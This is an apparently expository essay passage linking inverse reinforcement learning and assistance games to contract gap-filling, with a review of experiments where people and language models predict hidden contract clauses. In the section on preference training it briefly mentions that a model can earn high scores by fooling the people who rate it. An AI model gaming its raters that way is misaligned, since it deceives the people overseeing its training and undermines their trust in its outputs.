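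This formula looks like the one in the manager example, but it applies to whole routes instead of single actions. For example, three equally good routes might lead from the mill to the bakery. One goes left, and the other two go right together before they split. If the formula applied to each turn separately, the left-hand route would get a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, merely because of where the fork is. Maximum-entropy IRL gives each route a probability of one third.

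The data covered 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. On trips held out for testing, the model's most probable route overlapped with the real one for 78.8% of the distance. A model that worked turn by turn scored 77.3%, and one that always predicted the fastest route scored 72.4%. Learning what drivers cared about therefore helped noticeably, while the choice between the two models that did so mattered much less. The test measured route prediction, which a model can do well without having found the drivers' real reasons.

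### The economists' version

Economists had been working on the same inverse problem since the 1980s with dynamic discrete choice models. A labour economist, for example, might watch workers choose between job offers and try to recover the preferences that explain their choices. These models assume that a person always picks the best option, but that the worth of each option includes a random shock that she can see and the economist cannot. If the punctual manager waits at the bridge, for instance, the lorry may have a flat tyre that the economist doesn't know about.

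Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, showed that a later form of maximum-entropy IRL is equivalent to an economists' method from the 1980s when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Kang gives a proof that doesn't need weighted sums. In the IRL model, the person maximises her reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices varied. In the economists' model, she maximises her reward plus random shocks. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, with the right scale and average, the same reward function gives exactly the same choice probabilities in both models, so no record of her behaviour, however long, could distinguish between them.

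This ambiguity matters to anyone acting for the manager. If she waited by mistake, a good assistant would have sent the lorry round. If she had a reason the observer couldn't see, the assistant should have left her decision alone. Charny asks a very similar question about how far a court should idealise the parties. The judge must decide whether to correct the baker's mistaken belief about the cost of the detour or respect the choice the baker would have made because of it. Neither the assistant nor the judge can decide from behaviour alone.

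### How IRL differs from imitation

In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, a program learns to predict the expert's action in each situation and takes that action, without inferring any reward. In an example from *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a program trained this way learns to turn right at a particular junction. An IRL program instead looks for the features of the expert's routes that explain the turn.

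Cloning needs only a list of situations and actions, but small errors can build up. Once a cloned driver makes a wrong turn, it is in a place the expert rarely went, where it has little to copy and is likely to go wrong again. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* cites a theorem that the worst-case number of mistakes grows with the square of the length of the task. If the learner can practise, and the expert says what she would have done in the situations it gets into, the number grows only in proportion to the length. That remedy is still imitation, so compounding errors are not a decisive argument for IRL.

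The better argument is that a reward function can be used in new circumstances. A program that has only copied a year of trips across a bridge has no example to follow when the bridge closes, whereas a program with a reward function can calculate a new policy for the changed roads. That policy is only as good as the reward function. If the program has wrongly inferred that the driver dislikes hills, it will avoid a hilly detour.

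The boundary between IRL and imitation is not always sharp. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) includes GAIL in its history of IRL. GAIL trains one network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and trains the learner to behave in ways that network can't tell apart from the expert's. The learner ends up matching the expert's behaviour, which is the aim of imitation.

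In these terms, a lawyer who fills a gap with the usual clause from similar contracts is imitating other drafters, and the strong thesis requires more than imitation.

### Cooperative IRL

So far the manager has acted as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with using ordinary IRL to build helpful machines. The first is that a robot that sees people wanting coffee in the morning might learn to want coffee for itself, when it should bring coffee to them. The paper considers this easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed goal of serving the person's wishes. The harder problem is that efficient behaviour is often a poor way to teach. Someone who makes her own coffee as fast as she can won't stop to show the robot where the spare coffee is.

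"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models the problem as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but at the start only the person knows what it depends on. In one example, the person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the person and a paperclip 0.49. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot using ordinary IRL would conclude that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1.00 from her own work, but the robot concludes that she cares about both and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's.

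Ordinary IRL is the robot's best response to a person who acts as if she were alone, but the example shows that acting this way may not be her best response to such a robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested this in simulations where a person steers a robot around a grid and the robot then takes over. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after the person took routes designed to teach it than after she took routes that collected the most reward. It also did best when it assumed a moderate amount of noise in the person's choices. With β at zero, the robot learned nothing, and with β very high, too many reward functions predicted the same route.

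*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes later work in which the person chooses actions partly for what they convey, and the robot interprets them as deliberate signals. Contract drafters who write with the courts' rules in mind are in a similar position. But this work models the interaction as a game in which both players have the same reward, unlike the mill and the bakery.

Researchers now usually call these problems assistance games. For years they could solve only tiny ones. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant for the block-building game Minecraft that helps a player build a house without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs the player wants. The assistant predicts the player's goal and next actions, and uses these predictions to plan its own actions. A simulated player working alone placed or broke about 200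 blocks and completed 71% of the house. With the assistant, the player needed about 158 such actions, and together they completed 80%. Real people also needed fewer actions with the assistant. The assistant learned from corrections too. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the others at that height.

The general problem is still hard. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a version in which a person and an assistant interact repeatedly. These algorithms are guaranteed to approach about 63% of the best possible result. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless a widely held conjecture about the limits of computation is false.

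### Current uses and language models

IRL is now an important method in many areas of robotics. Engineers also use it in self-driving cars, inferring reward functions from expert drivers to guide the car on roads it hasn't seen. Some newer robotics systems instead use camera images to score how far a task has progressed, without trying to explain anybody's behaviour. The people observed in IRL need not cooperate. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies maximum-entropy IRL to fraud, so that the recovered rewards describe what the fraudsters wanted.

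The largest application of IRL, if it counts as IRL, is training language models. A model first learns to predict the next word in text, which is behaviour cloning on a very large scale. Developers then often ask people to pick the better of two answers to the same question, which is usually easier than writing a good answer. They use many such choices to train a reward model that scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

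The standard formula for learning from comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model:

probability that A beats B = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

This is noisy rationality with two options and β = 1. If one answer scores 2 points more than another, people are expected to prefer it 88% of the time, as often as the punctual manager takes the detour. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, adjusts the language model's own probabilities to fit the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* counts both methods as IRL because both infer preferences from human feedback.

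That is a looser use of the term than Ng and Russell's. Their expert was pursuing her own goal, and her behaviour revealed it as a by-product, whereas the people who compare answers are asked to judge results they don't have to achieve themselves. This makes the evidence easier to collect, but Laidlaw and colleagues emphasise that it creates a new weakness, because a model can earn high scores by fooling the people who rate it. They add that this kind of training doesn't encourage a model to stay uncertain about what the user wants, so it has little reason to ask. The inference still has the same form, and it can use other kinds of evidence too. Inverse reward design, for example, treats a written reward function as evidence of what its designer meant.

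## Can gap-filling be written as inverse reinforcement learning?

To write gap-filling as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), we need a courtroom counterpart for each part of an IRL problem. The observed behaviour is the hardest part to match. The taxi study had data from more than 100,000 miles of driving, whereas a judge has a signed document, a price, perhaps some earlier deals, and a record of what each side did before the dispute.

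### Contracts as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a recipe for learning from almost any evidence of what a person wants. They treat whatever she does as a choice from a set of options. The observer has to know what the options were and what each would have led to. When somebody switches a robot off, for example, she could have left it running. Switching it off leads to a robot that stops where it is, and leaving it on leads to a robot that carries on with its plan. The robot should conclude that she thought the plan was worse than stopping, and should avoid similar plans in future. As a formula:

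probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(β × value of what the option leads to)

Jeon and colleagues also assume noisy rationality, but they allow the act to be only indirectly connected to the outcome the person cares about. They apply this model to demonstrations, comparisons, spoken instructions and even the state of a room, since neatly aligned shoes are evidence that somebody wanted them that way.

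Signing a clause fits the recipe well because the parties could have signed a different clause or none, and each option would have led to different deliveries and payments. The other parts match up as follows.

| Part of an IRL problem | Counterpart in a contract dispute | In the flour case |
|---|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | Signed terms, price, past dealings and performance | The fixed price, an insurance clause, a year of deliveries |
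| Options not taken | Other terms and prices open to the parties | A lower price, with the bakery paying for detours |
| Model of the environment | What both sides knew when they contracted | The roads, the cost of fuel, the bakery's van |
| Reward function | The parties' aims | Flour on time, at a low and predictable cost |
| Prior | Trade practice | What other mills and bakeries agree about delivery costs |
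| β | How carefully the parties drafted | Whether they hired solicitors or copied a form |
| Best action in a new situation | The missing term | Who drives and who pays when the bridge closes |

(The table treats the mill and the bakery as if they had a single set of aims, which is an assumption that needs its own defence.)

Price belongs in the first row because people pay for unwritten terms. Arbel and Hoffman cite a field experiment in which buyers priced a contract with no warranty terms much as they would price one that spelled out the warranties American law supplies by default.

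The second row is more difficult. In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon*, Judge Cardozo inferred Wood's promise to make reasonable efforts partly from the exclusive rights and the split of profits. But Arbel and Hoffman also cite research by Victor Goldberg, who found that an earlier licence of Wood's, for Kewpie dolls, contained an express promise of best efforts. If Wood knew about such clauses and signed without one, the omission looks like a choice, which is evidence against the term Cardozo added. But the earlier licence also shows that Wood was used to making this kind of promise, which supports adding the term. The better reading depends on whether anybody considered including the clause this time. Jeon and colleagues warn that when an observer has to guess the options, as here, a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward function.

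### Inverse reward design

A contract also resembles a written reward function. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed that a machine should treat the reward function it is given as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the settings the designer had in mind. They call the written function a proxy for the true one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) draws the same distinction, on the grounds that the true reward function is too complex to write down exactly.

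In the paper's main example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt and grass. The robot then encounters lava, which her reward function doesn't penalise. If it follows the function literally, it may drive straight in. Inverse reward design takes into account that a function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same routes on Alice's test maps, so the missing penalty isn't evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

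The method assumes that designers usually write reward functions that work well in the settings they foresee:

probability of the written reward ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the foreseen setting)

Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward function. The exact calculation usually takes too much computing, because it has to cover everything the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest a shortcut in which the robot computes how it would behave in the foreseen setting if it followed the written reward, treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it, and runs maximum-entropy IRL on these imagined demonstrations. The value of β determines how many demonstrations the robot assumes. This helps the strong thesis, because interpreting a written instruction can then be approximately the same calculation as IRL.

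They tested the idea on simulated maps. The foreseen maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the new ones were 5% lava. The robot chose routes that were acceptable even under the worst of the plausible reward functions. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and had to rely on 50 raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when they first had to sort all terrain into the types Alice knew about, because this sometimes mislabelled lava as the target.

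Suppose again that the flour contract requires delivery "by the bridge road". While the bridge is open, this clause produces the same deliveries as "by the cheapest open road". If the parties never thought about closures, their wording isn't evidence that they wanted deliveries to stop when the bridge closed. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* gives a similar example. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties probably didn't intend it to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop.

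Inverse reward design fits contracts better than IRL from observed actions does, because the main evidence in most contract disputes is a text, and sometimes the parties fall out before there is much conduct to observe. Inverse reward design also takes the foreseen circumstances into account, much as English judges put themselves in the position of reasonable people at the time of the contract.

It can also explain why an omission is sometimes significant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to how people interpret ordinary speech. If someone says that some of the apples are red, you normally infer that not all are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". Similarly, if the mill and the bakery did discuss closures and still wrote "by the bridge road", the narrow wording is evidence that they meant it.

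The Delaware Supreme Court decided the Johnson & Johnson case on a closely related question, which was what the parties could have foreseen, whereas inverse reward design depends on what they did foresee. The trial judge found that both sides had assumed the quicker approval procedure would be available. If so, inverse reward design would treat the procedure's name in the contract as a proxy for approval to sell the robot. The regulator's warning before the deal makes that finding less secure, because parties who had the alternative in mind would have chosen the narrower words deliberately.

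Past contracts can also be used as evidence of what the parties wanted. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a designer writes a separate reward function for each of several settings, and a program combines them to estimate the single true function behind them. A series of yearly flour contracts could be combined in the same way if one covered snow and another covered roadworks. However, the method assumes that the designer writes each function independently. Lawyers often copy last year's contract, so ten copies of a clause may provide little more evidence than one.

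The comparison is weaker once somebody has to act on the inference. An uncertain robot can go round the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that this caution would also make it avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, and they expect it to need to ask its designer questions. A judge can't avoid choosing, because either the mill or the bakery has to bear the £40. And if the judge asks them now what they would have wanted, each has a reason to give the answer that saves it money.

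### Who bears the cost of the detour?

Suppose the judge must decide who bears unexpected delivery costs. The mill bears them in seven out of ten contracts between other mills and bakeries that cover these costs, so the judge starts with a probability of 0.7.

The evidence shows that the bakery paid more than the usual price for flour. A mill that takes on a risk normally charges for it, so the judge estimates that such a premium would appear in 60% of contracts where the mill bears the costs and 20% of those where the bakery does. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for the mill and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for the bakery. The probability that the mill bears the costs therefore rises from 0.7 to 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.06) = 0.875.

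But another clause requires the bakery to insure the flour in transit, which suggests that the bakery took on the risks of the journey. The judge puts the chance of such a clause at 20% if the mill bears the costs and 70% if the bakery does. The probability that the mill bears the costs therefore falls to 0.175 / (0.175 + 0.0875), or about 0.67.

| Evidence | Likelihood if the mill bears the costs | Likelihood if the bakery does | Probability that the mill bears them |
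|---|---|---|---|
| Trade practice | – | – | 0.7 |
| Price premium | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.875 |
| Insurance clause | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.67 |

A judge who chooses the more probable answer will make the mill pay for the detour. The premium and the insurance clause nearly cancel out, so the result depends on trade practice. If other contracts in the trade were evenly split, the same two pieces of evidence would give a probability of 0.46 that the mill bears the cost, and the bakery would pay.

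The result also depends on where the clauses came from. If the bakery uses a printed form that includes the insurance clause in every purchase, the clause is equally likely whoever bears the costs, so the probability stays at 0.875. The calculation also assumes that the premium and the insurance clause are independent once we know who bears the costs. That would be wrong if, for example, the parties had traded one for the other.

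### Bayesian theories of legal interpretation

Perry, in *Strained Interpretations*, describes how a court could use the same method on statutes. Perry prefers odds to probabilities, which makes the arithmetic shorter:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

In the flour case, the prior odds that the mill bears the costs are 7 to 3. The premium is three times as likely if it does, and the insurance clause is two-sevenths as likely, so the final odds are 7/3 × 3 × 2/7 = 2, or 2 to 1.

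For a statute with two possible meanings, the court would estimate how likely the legislature was to choose that wording if it intended each meaning. The prior odds would come from what the court knows about the legislature's abilities, goals and values. Perry thinks courts often do something close to this when they interpret statutes, but doesn't suggest that judges do it openly, and notes that the Court of Appeal of England and Wales rejected Bayesian methods in a 2010 criminal case. The only earlier use of Bayes' theorem in legal interpretation that Perry knew of was Listokin's *Bayesian Contractual Interpretation* (2010), which applied it to contracts.

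Perry's court would also need a standard of proof. Usually a meaning must be more likely than not, but the law can set a higher standard. Supporters of the strong thesis could use this to account for the officious bystander test. Odds of two to one would satisfy the usual standard, but they are far too low for both parties to say "Oh, of course!" So the test could be an ordinary inference with a demanding standard of proof. But that can't explain Lord Neuberger's stricter rule that such agreement is necessary but not sufficient. Perry also points out that Bayes' theorem alone doesn't determine what anyone should do. For example, evidence that somebody is probably a murderer doesn't settle whether a jury should convict.

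Stein (2022), in *Probabilism in Legal Interpretation*, argues that the meaning of a legal rule is a matter of fact. The judge considers all the relevant information, lists the plausible meanings, and adopts the one most likely to be correct. Stein, a justice of the Israeli Supreme Court, uses this method in judgments, for example to decide whether "product" covers real estate in a law against discrimination in sales. His theory covers statutes and constitutions, but he compares a ban on vehicles in a park to a private note from Jane Roe asking John Doe not to use his vehicles there. If the method works for private notes, it should work for the express terms of contracts. It is harder to apply to gaps, because Jane Roe meant something by her note, but the mill and the bakery may never have thought about the bridge.

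Stein's last step also differs from Bayesian IRL, which acts on the weighted average of the candidate reward functions. For the manager who took one detour and waited once, that average favoured the detour. A judge who followed Stein would act only on the more probable view of her and would tell the lorry to wait.

*Midstream Contract Interpretation* (Schwartz and Sepe, 2024) gives the closest description of contract cases. It imagines a seller who believes the contract always allows her to deliver widget X, and a buyer who believes it requires the cheaper widget Y when demand is low. When demand falls, a court has to work out the parties' "type", meaning which of them is right about the deal. It combines signals, including the written contract, what the seller was ready to deliver, and sometimes the commercial background.

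Schwartz and Sepe say that American courts disagree about how much of this evidence to use. New York courts rely mainly on the contract itself, because they think this is more faithful to the deal and more predictable. California courts admit more of the background, because they expect it to improve their chance of finding the type. In IRL terms, the California courts observe more behaviour. Schwartz and Sepe add that the parties must also guess the court's type, and if they guess differently, they may go to trial even when a new deal would benefit them both.

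### The missing reward function

Schwartz and Sepe use "type" to mean the performance that the parties meant to trade, such as widget X or widget Y, so a type is closer to a missing term than to a reward function. The calculation for the mill and the bakery similarly went straight from the evidence to a term, without estimating what either party wanted or how much. Even if judges reason in a Bayesian way, that doesn't show that they are doing IRL, because Bayes' rule works equally well for deciding whether it rained last night. The people and language models that Arbel and Hoffman asked to guess hidden clauses didn't need a reward function either.

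An economic model by Shavell (2006) does include almost exactly a reward function. Shavell also speaks of the parties' type, but defines it as their payoff function, which gives what they gain or lose from each action in each set of circumstances. Shavell assumes that courts cannot observe this function, so they have to use the same method of interpretation for everybody. The best method is the one that makes contracts most valuable on average across all types, after subtracting the cost of writing them. The courts in the model therefore don't try to infer the parties' payoff function from the evidence in each case.

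Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, uses the language of reinforcement learning to describe a contract as a record of the values that the parties give to actions in particular states. A gap is then a state and an action without a value. Taking the detour when the bridge is closed would be one example. The strong thesis relies on the same idea of a gap, but Nay fills the gap differently, observing that courts often use general standards such as "reasonable" and proposing that AI systems learn these standards from legal texts.

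Nay's system converts court opinions into states, actions and rewards. In one example, M&T Bank adds six of its own expensive, poorly performing funds to its employees' retirement plan, and the system records a negative reward. That reward represents the court's view of the bank's conduct and is not inferred from what the bank or its employees wanted. Nay offers law as a resource for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people want. Nay doesn't claim that filling a contract gap is the same operation as learning a reward function.

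Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues more boldly that judging and alignment "share a fundamental structure". Judges extrapolate from precedent and language models extrapolate from training data, and both need values to choose between answers that this material supports equally well. Caputo mainly compares Ronald Dworkin's theory of law, which emphasises principles, to Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, and Cass Sunstein's account of legal reasoning by analogy to methods that guide a model with decided cases. But the shared structure concerns judging in general, where the evidence is how other people decided other cases. Inferring the aims of two contracting parties has no special role in it.

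None of these works shows that judges use a reward function to fill gaps, but we can add one to the flour case. Suppose the judge asks whether the bakery wanted to be rid of the risks of the road or wanted the cheapest possible flour. If it wanted to be rid of the risks, we set the reward for paying the premium 0.41 higher than for not paying it, and the reward for accepting the insurance clause 1.39 lower than for refusing it. If it wanted cheap flour, we set the reward for paying the premium 1.39 lower and the reward for accepting the clause 0.85 higher. With β = 1, the formula for noisy rationality gives the same likelihoods as before, 0.6 and 0.2 for the premium and 0.2 and 0.7 for the clause. If the prior probability that the bakery wanted to be rid of the risks is also still 0.7, the judge becomes 67% confident that it did, in which case the missing term should make the mill pay.

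So gap-filling can be written as IRL, at least in a simple case. But this is a weak result, because any probability between 0 and 1 corresponds to some difference in value. We could fit a reward function to almost any judgment after the fact, even if the judge never considered what the parties wanted.

Inferring a reward function rather than a single term matters when the next gap appears. Suppose a landslide blocks the detour too, and the flour spoils while the lorry waits. A judge who has inferred that the bakery paid to avoid the risks of the road already has a reason to put this loss on the mill, whereas one who has inferred only a term about delivery costs has to start again with new evidence about spoiled flour.

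## How much of a missing term can be recovered from the rest of the contract?

We invented the likelihoods in the flour calculation. To use the same method in a real dispute, a judge would need to know how much the rest of the contract reveals about the missing term. Contract scholars have long assumed that it reveals very little, so a judge must rely mostly on legal defaults, commercial custom or a personal view of good policy. Arbel and Hoffman pointed out that nobody had tested this assumption, and they tested it in *Generative Gap Filling*.

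In one study, researchers took real contracts, hid a clause that the parties had negotiated, and asked people and language models to predict it. Researchers have tested readers on deleted words since the 1950s, and developers train some language models in a similar way. The method lets experimenters check each prediction against the clause the parties agreed to, which courts can rarely do.

### A hidden clause about bottles

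One of the contracts came from a lawsuit between CKS, which makes plastic bottles, and Milo's Tea Company, which had agreed to buy from CKS all the bottles of certain kinds that it needed. Arbel and Hoffman made up a dispute about this contract. Milo's tells CKS that it expects to need about 110,000 extra bottles for a marketing campaign. CKS makes them and stores them for several months. Milo's then says it doesn't want them. CKS would struggle to sell them to anyone else, so it delivers them anyway and asks for payment.

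The hidden clause dealt with stock that CKS held because of a purchase order or a forecast. If the stock became obsolete, or CKS had held it for more than three months, CKS could deliver it and send a bill. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose one of four answers:

- Milo's owes nothing, because the parties never agreed to use forecasts to plan stock.
- Milo's owes nothing, because only signed purchase orders count.
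- Milo's must pay, because CKS relied on its projection.
- Milo's must pay, because CKS has held the bottles for so long.

Arbel and Hoffman marked the third answer as correct. They admit that the fourth is tempting, since the clause mentions three months, and they call its grammar awkward. So they had to do some interpreting to mark the answers, even with the clause in front of them.

In the other two disputes, a talent agency claims its commission after an injured rapper cancels a show, and a law firm claims its fee after a client settles without telling it. The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six language models that Arbel and Hoffman ran 20 times each. They used the strongest models available when they recruited the public, and didn't switch to newer ones, which might have been exposed to the contracts or news of the study.

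Guessing would give the right answer 25% of the time. The public scored 55%, the law students slightly better, and the lawyers about 59%, but these differences were not statistically significant. The models averaged 88.3%, from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. On the bottles, the lawyers did worse than everyone else. Most of the lawyers who got it wrong thought that only signed purchase orders counted, which is probably the usual arrangement in the trade. Their experience led them to the standard term, but these parties had agreed to something else.

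Readers who got the first question right then answered another about the details of the same clause. Guessing would get both right 6.25% of the time. People got both right about 26% of the time and the models 54%. For the bottles, the second question asked what price CKS could charge. The hidden clause let CKS choose between the current market price, $8,950, and the cost of materials and storage, $6,400. Of the 120 model runs, 84 reached this question and all of them got it wrong, while people did far better. In 81 of those runs, the model chose $8,516, the price listed in the first section of the contract.

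The models scored zero on this part of the bottles dispute, so they must have got both answers right about 81% of the time in the other two disputes. Their failure still matters for gap-filling, because a court has to order payment of a particular sum. A judge who knows that the mill should take the detour, but not who pays the £40, has recovered only part of the missing term.

### This contract or contracts in general?

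A reader can predict a hidden clause from the text of the contract or from knowledge of how similar deals usually work. To separate the two, Arbel and Hoffman rewrote each contract to favour the other side, but kept the questions and possible answers the same. In another version, they gave the models only the contract's title and the dispute. They also tested the models on 119 other commercial contracts, nearly all filed with the American securities regulator in 2025 and 2026.

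| What the models had to predict | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Clauses in the three original contracts | 88% |
| The same, with the deal reversed | 60% |
| The same, with the contract withheld | 68% |
| Clauses in 119 other contracts | 87% |
| Those that matched the usual default | 93.6% |
| Those that reversed it | 59.8% |

The models beat chance by 63 percentage points when given the contract and by 43 points, about two-thirds as much, without it. This fits Arbel and Hoffman's estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations and one-third from the particular contract.

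The results behind that average differed widely across the three disputes. For the bottles and the law firm's fee, the models did just as well without the contract. The whole drop came from the rapper's contract, where accuracy fell to just above chance. This was the clearest case of a model learning from the text, but it was an easy one, because a visible section already provided that a cancellation would not affect the agency's right to commission. That section answered most of the question, leaving open how much commission the agency would get and whether there were exceptions.

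The 119 contracts are better evidence because they are varied. The models were right about 98% of the hidden clauses in promissory notes and 95% of those in credit agreements, which tend to follow templates. They did worse on employment agreements (76%) and on promises to cover the other side's losses (61%), where parties bargain more over the details. Two of the models had finished training before the parties filed 112 of the contracts, and they did as well on those as on the full set, so memory of the documents can't explain the results.

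The rates for ordinary and unusual clauses give a rough idea of how much the text contributed. They average out to 87% only if about 22 of the 119 clauses reversed the default, meaning the term that the law or the market would normally supply. Someone who knew every default and always guessed it would have been right about the other 97 clauses, or 82% of the total, without opening a single contract. The models got about 13 of the 22 unusual clauses right and about 6 of the ordinary ones wrong, so overall they did only slightly better than this imaginary expert. (A language model sorted the clauses into the two groups, and Arbel and Hoffman treat the split as suggestive.)

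Still, 13 out of 22 is a good result, because giving the default every time would have scored close to zero on those clauses. The models must have used something in the contracts that pointed away from the default. All six models missed the same five clauses, each of which reversed a default. One of these let a licensee pass on its rights to anyone without the owner's consent.

In a further test on 145 contracts, models were asked which side should win. Arbel and Hoffman picked out the disputes that models usually got wrong when given only a description. Seeing the contract raised accuracy on these from 26% to 49%, about the 50% expected from a coin toss. The text corrected the models' misleading expectations but did not give them a reliable answer.

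These results suggest that a contract's express terms give a judge some evidence of what a missing term would have been. They also suggest that this evidence is weakest when the parties wanted something unusual, which is when a judge most needs it.

### From hidden clauses to real gaps

The parties had thought of, agreed on and written down every clause used in these experiments. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that writing a clause may leave traces elsewhere in the document. For example, if the mill and the bakery had written a clause about closed roads, the contract might also define an "alternative route" or list a price for extra mileage. If they had never thought about closed roads, the contract would contain no such traces.

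Real gaps could be easier or harder to fill than hidden clauses. People tend to write down what isn't obvious, so the terms they leave out may be more predictable. But the models were trained on many written clauses, and because parties usually settle when both can predict the result, the gaps that reach court may mostly concern surprises or old disagreements.

Arbel and Hoffman think their test is closest to a case where the parties agreed on a term but failed to write it down. It is also fairly close to a case where the parties would clearly have agreed if they had thought about the point. Arbel and Hoffman guess that most live disputes are of these two kinds, but they haven't tested this. The experiments provide little evidence about gaps where the parties disagreed or left the point open on purpose, or where the legal test is what would be fair.

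Arbel and Hoffman cite a field experiment on unwritten warranties, from Listokin's *The Meaning of Contractual Silence* (2010), which suggests that silence can have a fairly definite meaning. Buyers there seemed to pay for the default when the contract was silent. If buyers do this, a court that supplies the default gives them roughly what they paid for, and a gap-filler may need only a good knowledge of defaults. But warranties are a familiar subject with a well-known legal rule, so the experiment is weaker evidence about closed bridges, for which neither side may have paid anything.

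### Can anyone check the models' answers?

The masking experiments are partly a reply to critics. In an earlier article, Arbel and Hoffman had used language models to interpret the words of contracts. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argued that the models' answers were unreliable, and that even reliable answers might measure something other than meaning. (Stein here is David Stein, a law professor, not the Israeli judge.)

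One of their examples is a prenuptial agreement under which millions of dollars depended on how long the marriage had lasted, measured until either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew her filing, and filed again several years later. The model in the earlier article rated "second" more than 100 times as likely as "first" to be the word for the filing that counted. When Grimmelmann and colleagues asked a later version of the model the same question, it rated "first" more than twice as likely as "second".

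Small changes in wording also affected the later version. It favoured the first filing by two to one when completing "the ___ filing", but the second by five to one when completing "the date of the ___ filing". When Grimmelmann and colleagues made the question multiple choice, GPT-3.5 chose option A about 91% of the time, whichever filing option A was.

Grimmelmann and colleagues found the same problem with an ordinary word. An American judge had asked ChatGPT for the "ordinary meaning" of "landscaping", and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted. When they repeated the judge's questions 1,000 times with GPT-3.5, most responses gave no clear answer, but yes was more common than no. When they began with "whats landscaping mean?", no was six times as common as yes.

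These models are now several generations old, and Arbel and Hoffman have answered part of the criticism with newer results. They shuffled the possible answers in the three main disputes, varied the prompts, and used models from different developers, which gave mostly the same answers. In the 119 contracts they found a slight preference for the last option, but it didn't affect any result they reported.

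Jonathan Choi made a similar criticism in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, using newer models. Choi reworded each of five legal scenarios 2,000 times and found that the models' judgments depended heavily on the phrasing, the choice of model and the method of extracting an answer. Arbel and Hoffman reply that Choi measured how widely the scores spread, whereas a litigant cares about how often the verdict changes. When they recalculated the results for one model, GPT-4.1, the verdict changed in at most 3% of rewordings in two scenarios and at most 9% in a third. In the other two, it was close to a coin toss. All five scenarios came from hard appeals, so verdicts in ordinary disputes would probably be more stable, but hard cases are also where a party is most likely to look for a helpful wording.

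Arbel and Hoffman also argue that people are no more consistent than models. In another part of Choi's study, people and models judged the ordinary meaning of words, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. A typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points away from the average human answer, and the three models were 19.7 to 24.1 points away. By this measure, a model is about as good a guide to common usage as one person picked at random. That is a fair reply to anyone who assumes judges do better, but it gives little reason to treat the model as an authority.

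*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) reached conclusions closer to Choi's. Slight changes in a question's format could produce very different legal readings, and the models' answers matched human judgments only moderately at best. The paper warns that a party with an interest in the outcome could exploit this.

*False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008), which Arbel and Hoffman cite, used surveys to study how people overestimate the number of others who share their reading of a contract. This bias is a particular danger for the officious bystander test, because a judge who finds a term obvious may too easily imagine both parties saying "Oh, of course!"

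The objection that the models may measure the wrong thing is deeper, because better models would not remove it. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that a test of accuracy needs an independent benchmark. They describe a lawyer, Adam Unikowsky, who asked Claude to decide 37 US Supreme Court cases. Claude agreed with the Court in 27 of them, but Unikowsky often found its reasoning more persuasive than the Court's. If he is right, the Court's decisions can't serve as the benchmark. Grimmelmann and colleagues find a similar circularity in Arbel and Hoffman's earlier article, which treated accuracy as making the best guess about what the parties would have said, and also implied that the models made the best guesses.

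Testing a model on a hidden clause avoids the circularity, because the parties wrote the answer before anybody asked the model. This is a strong reply for contracts like those in the experiments, but it doesn't fully meet the objection for real gaps, where there is no written term to check the prediction against. There the case for the models depends on the assumption that written and unwritten terms follow the same patterns. Arbel and Hoffman think it would be surprising if they didn't, since the same bargaining produced both.

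### Using a prediction as evidence

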